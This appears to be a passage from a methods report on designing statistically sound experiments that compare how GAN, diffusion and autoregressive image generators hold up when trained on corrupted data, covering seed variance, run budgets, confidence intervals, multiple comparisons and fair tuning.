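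These were predictive models, so the proportions may differ for generators. Still, it takes no extra work to give each run its own random subset of the photographs and its own draw of the noise or fog.

Runs that share a choice also share its luck. If V is the variance of a single result and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the mean of k runs has the variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V.

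If V is the variance of a single run's score, the mean of five runs has a variance of 0.28V when the pairwise correlation between runs is 0.1, compared with 0.20V when the runs are independent. With the same correlation, even unlimited runs would leave a variance of 0.10V, the same as ten independent runs (own calculations).

Tuning takes more compute to repeat than any other choice. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 results when they tuned for each one, and 21 hours when they tuned once. Tuning once and varying everything else was the most precise of the lower-compute methods, though on some tasks 100 such runs gave an estimate only about as precise as two fully retuned runs. The lab has enough compute to tune once, but its error bars will leave out some of the variation from tuning.

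### Counting the runs

Three corruptions at three levels make nine corrupted conditions, and clean data is the tenth. With three architectures, two datasets and five seeds, the lab needs 3 × 2 × 10 × 5 = 300 training runs.

If the data were corrupted only after training, 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 training runs would be enough, because each trained network can be tested under all ten conditions. Chance variation in how well a network trains would also affect its clean and corrupted scores similarly, so it would largely cancel out when the drop between them is calculated.

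The lab can reduce the number of runs needed to test damaged training data in several ways. The table shows how large a difference between two architectures' drops in score could be due to chance on one dataset, averaged over all corruptions. These are our own calculations, which assume that scores vary by 3% between runs.

| Design | Training runs | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels, five seeds | 300 | 3.9% |
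| Two levels, five seeds | 210 | 4.0% |
| One level, five seeds | 120 | 4.3% |
| Three levels, three seeds | 180 | 5.1% |
| Three levels, two seeds | 120 | 6.2% |
| One level, eight clean runs and four per corruption | 120 | 3.8% |

With 120 runs, one corruption level and five seeds give a limit of 4.3%, while three levels and two seeds give 6.2%. Every drop is measured from the same clean score, and adding corrupted conditions doesn't make that score more precise. Moving some runs from the corrupted conditions to the clean one helps for the same reason.

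I would cut the third level first, because a mild and a strong level can still show that two curves cross, which is impossible with only one level. Dropping one corruption also leaves 210 runs and a limit of 4.0%, but the conclusion then covers one fewer kind of damage. Dropping an architecture leaves 200 runs and doesn't weaken the comparison between the other two.

The lab should cut the second dataset only after that, because without it the lab can't tell whether an interaction is specific to CIFAR-10. It should cut repeated seeds last, because with one run per condition it can't separate r from the interaction, or even estimate how much chance affected the results.

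The lab can extend the comparison without any more training by scoring the same generated images with a second feature extractor, or by comparing them with clean photographs as well as damaged ones.

### A worked example

These invented scores are for CIFAR-10 with the middle level of fog. Each is the geometric mean of five runs, and the runs vary by 3%.

| Invented example | GAN | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
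|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, clean | 12.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Inception-v3, fog | 15.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| DINOv2, clean | 300 | 120 | 150 |
| DINOv2, fog | 420 | 150 | 240 |
| Ratio | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.60 |

With Inception-v3, fog multiplies the diffusion model's score by 1.40, so C = ln 1.40 = 0.34. Without an interaction, the GAN's score would rise by the same factor, from 12.0 to 16.8. It rises only to 15.0, so AC for the GAN is ln(15.0/16.8) = −0.11.

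Each comparison of two drops uses four means, each over five runs, so its standard error on the log scale is 0.03 × √(4/5) = 0.027. For a 95% interval, the lab multiplies this by 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, because it has to estimate the 3% from its own runs and is making three comparisons.

| Ratio of the two drops | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion to GAN | 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20) | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) |
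| Autoregressive to GAN | 1.28 (1.19 to 1.37) | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) |
| Autoregressive to diffusion | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | 1.28 (1.19 to 1.37) |

The autoregressive model is the least robust with both extractors, so the lab can report that result for this fog and this dataset. The GAN ranks above the diffusion model with Inception-v3 but below it with DINOv2, and both intervals exclude 1.

The lab should report the result as undetermined and print both numbers. More seeds wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because chance didn't cause it. Averaging would be worse, because the geometric mean of 1.12 and 0.89 is 1.00, which readers could mistake for evidence that the two models are equally robust. The lab could ask people to rate the foggy images, or it could have chosen one extractor as decisive in advance and explained why.

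### Intervals from a few runs

The calculation above assumes that log scores roughly follow a bell curve. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a method without this assumption. They studied programs that learn to play Atari games, where three to five runs are common. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 games to see what smaller experiments would have found.

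Their method is the stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, it draws as many runs as the game originally had, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the lab's experiment, each combination of architecture, dataset and condition would take the place of a game.

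Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals work well with about ten or more runs but are too narrow with three. Resampling n runs multiplies the estimated standard error of a mean by √((n − 1)/n), making it 18% too small with three runs and 11% with five (own calculation). With five runs, I would trust the formula more, unless some fail badly.

They also advise calculating the interval for the difference between two methods, since the methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. They advise against reporting only "significant" or "not significant", which hides the size of the effect.

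Their recommendation to average only the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers, fits robustness less well. If fog makes one GAN run in five collapse, the lab wants to know about those failures, but this average would leave them out. Their performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each score, would show them.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose another criterion, based on the probability that A beats B in a single pair of runs. They call a difference meaningful if this probability can plausibly exceed 0.75 and chance is an unlikely explanation. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of the meaningful differences, while this criterion missed about 30%. But the simulations used 50 runs. With five pairs, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.2, which is too coarse to be much use.

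### Many comparisons at once

The full design contains 54 comparisons (3 pairs of architectures × 9 corrupted conditions × 2 datasets). Even if the architectures were equally robust, a 5% error rate per comparison would produce 2.7 false alarms on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 54 comparisons it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.31, so a gap has to be 69% larger to count (own calculations). Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the correction becomes very strict as the number of comparisons grows. The lab can avoid most of the increase in the multiplier by announcing three main comparisons beforehand, one for each pair of architectures, averaged over all the corruptions. It can still publish the other results as leads for further work.

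The worked example needs no further correction for using two extractors, because requiring both to agree before the lab makes a claim already makes false alarms rarer.

For combining results across datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues cite Demšar's 2006 recommendation of rank tests that treat each dataset as one observation, but they note that these tests have little power with three to five datasets. The Wilcoxon test, one of them, needs at least six datasets to get below the usual 5% threshold, even if the same method wins on all of them (own calculation). Bouthillier and colleagues also cite a 2017 proposal by Dror and colleagues to accept a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. A lab with two datasets can use this rule but not the rank tests, and its claim then covers only those two datasets.

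### How published studies compare with this design

The table sets three published experiments against the design.

| Control | Bae and colleagues | Peng and Jin | Li and Dong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative architectures | Diffusion, GAN | Autoregressive, diffusion | Diffusion |
| Target | Corrupted (stated for DDPM) | Clean | Clean |
| Same datasets for all models | Yes, except DDIM | No | Yes |
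| Same score for all models | Yes, FID | No | Yes, FID |
| Clean condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several levels or rates | Only DDPM with fog | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated training runs | None reported | None reported for generative models | Three |
| Training recipe | One set of settings stated | Different settings for each model | Identical except for the loss |

Bae and colleagues come closest to the design in their choice of data and score, but they did not repeat runs, so r cannot be estimated. Peng and Jin varied the corruption rate more systematically and trained every model from scratch, explaining that pretraining would be a confounding factor. But their language and image models share neither a dataset nor a score, so the AC term has no common scale. Li and Dong controlled the recipe best and were the only ones of the three to repeat runs, but they tested only one architecture, so there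 is no AC term to estimate.

A careful comparison would also benefit from the approach of Chen and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on wrong labels. They tested two kinds of label error and reported several scores, including density and coverage, which measure realism and variety separately.

### Can anyone afford this?

Most labs could not run 300 trainings of the largest image generators, but small models make the design feasible. Dufour and colleagues trained about 400 networks for their learning-rate experiment alone, each for 100,000 steps. Li and Dong also trained for 100,000 steps, with a network of only 35 million parameters. The ranking might change with model size, which a lab could check by repeating one comparison with larger models.

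Labs can also divide the same number of training runs differently. Maduabuchi and colleagues trained 73 video diffusion models, apparently one per setting. With 72 runs, a lab could compare two architectures on one dataset, using clean data and five corrupted conditions with six seeds each (own calculation). A lab limited to 20 runs could still compare two architectures on clean data and one corruption with five seeds each, which would support a narrower conclusion but still provide an error bar.

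### Are equal recipes fair?

The other objection is that architectures need different training settings. A GAN has to balance two networks against each other, while a diffusion model trains one network on a stable loss, so a learning rate that suits one may ruin the other's training. Bae and colleagues report one learning rate (0.0001) and one batch size (128) for their experiments. If the GANs also used these settings, the models were treated equally, but the settings may partly explain why the GANs scored so badly on clean data.

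Peng and Jin adapted the recipe instead, enlarging GPT-2's batches to stabilise training. This is defensible, since nobody would deploy a model that failed to converge. But they made no comparable adjustment for the diffusion models, so the experiment compares an adapted recipe with an unadapted one.

A better rule is to give each architecture the same number of tuning trials, within a range that suits it, and let the chosen settings differ. The lab selects the best settings for each architecture by the same score, then trains new networks with them, because luck probably raised the winning trial's score. The search can be fairly coarse, since Dufour and colleagues found that, with tuned guidance, three neighbouring learning rates gave equally good results within the variation between seeds.

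Even giving each architecture an equal tuning budget isn't neutral. A trial may take much longer for a diffusion model than for a GAN, so an equal number of trials can mean unequal computing time. An architecture with more settings needs more trials to find good ones, and a popular architecture starts from defaults that other people have already tuned. The lab should therefore publish the number of trials, the computing time and the ranges of settings it searched.

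The lab also has to decide whether to tune again for each corruption. With 20 trials per search, tuning once on clean data for each architecture and dataset adds 3 × 2 × 20 = 120 runs. Tuning separately for all ten conditions would take 1,200. As a compromise, the lab could retune only for the strongest level of each corruption on one dataset, which adds 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 runs to the original 120 (own calculations).

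If the ranking stays the same after retuning, the objection is much weaker. If the ranking reverses, robustness depends on the recipe, and the lab should report both rankings with the recipe that produced each.
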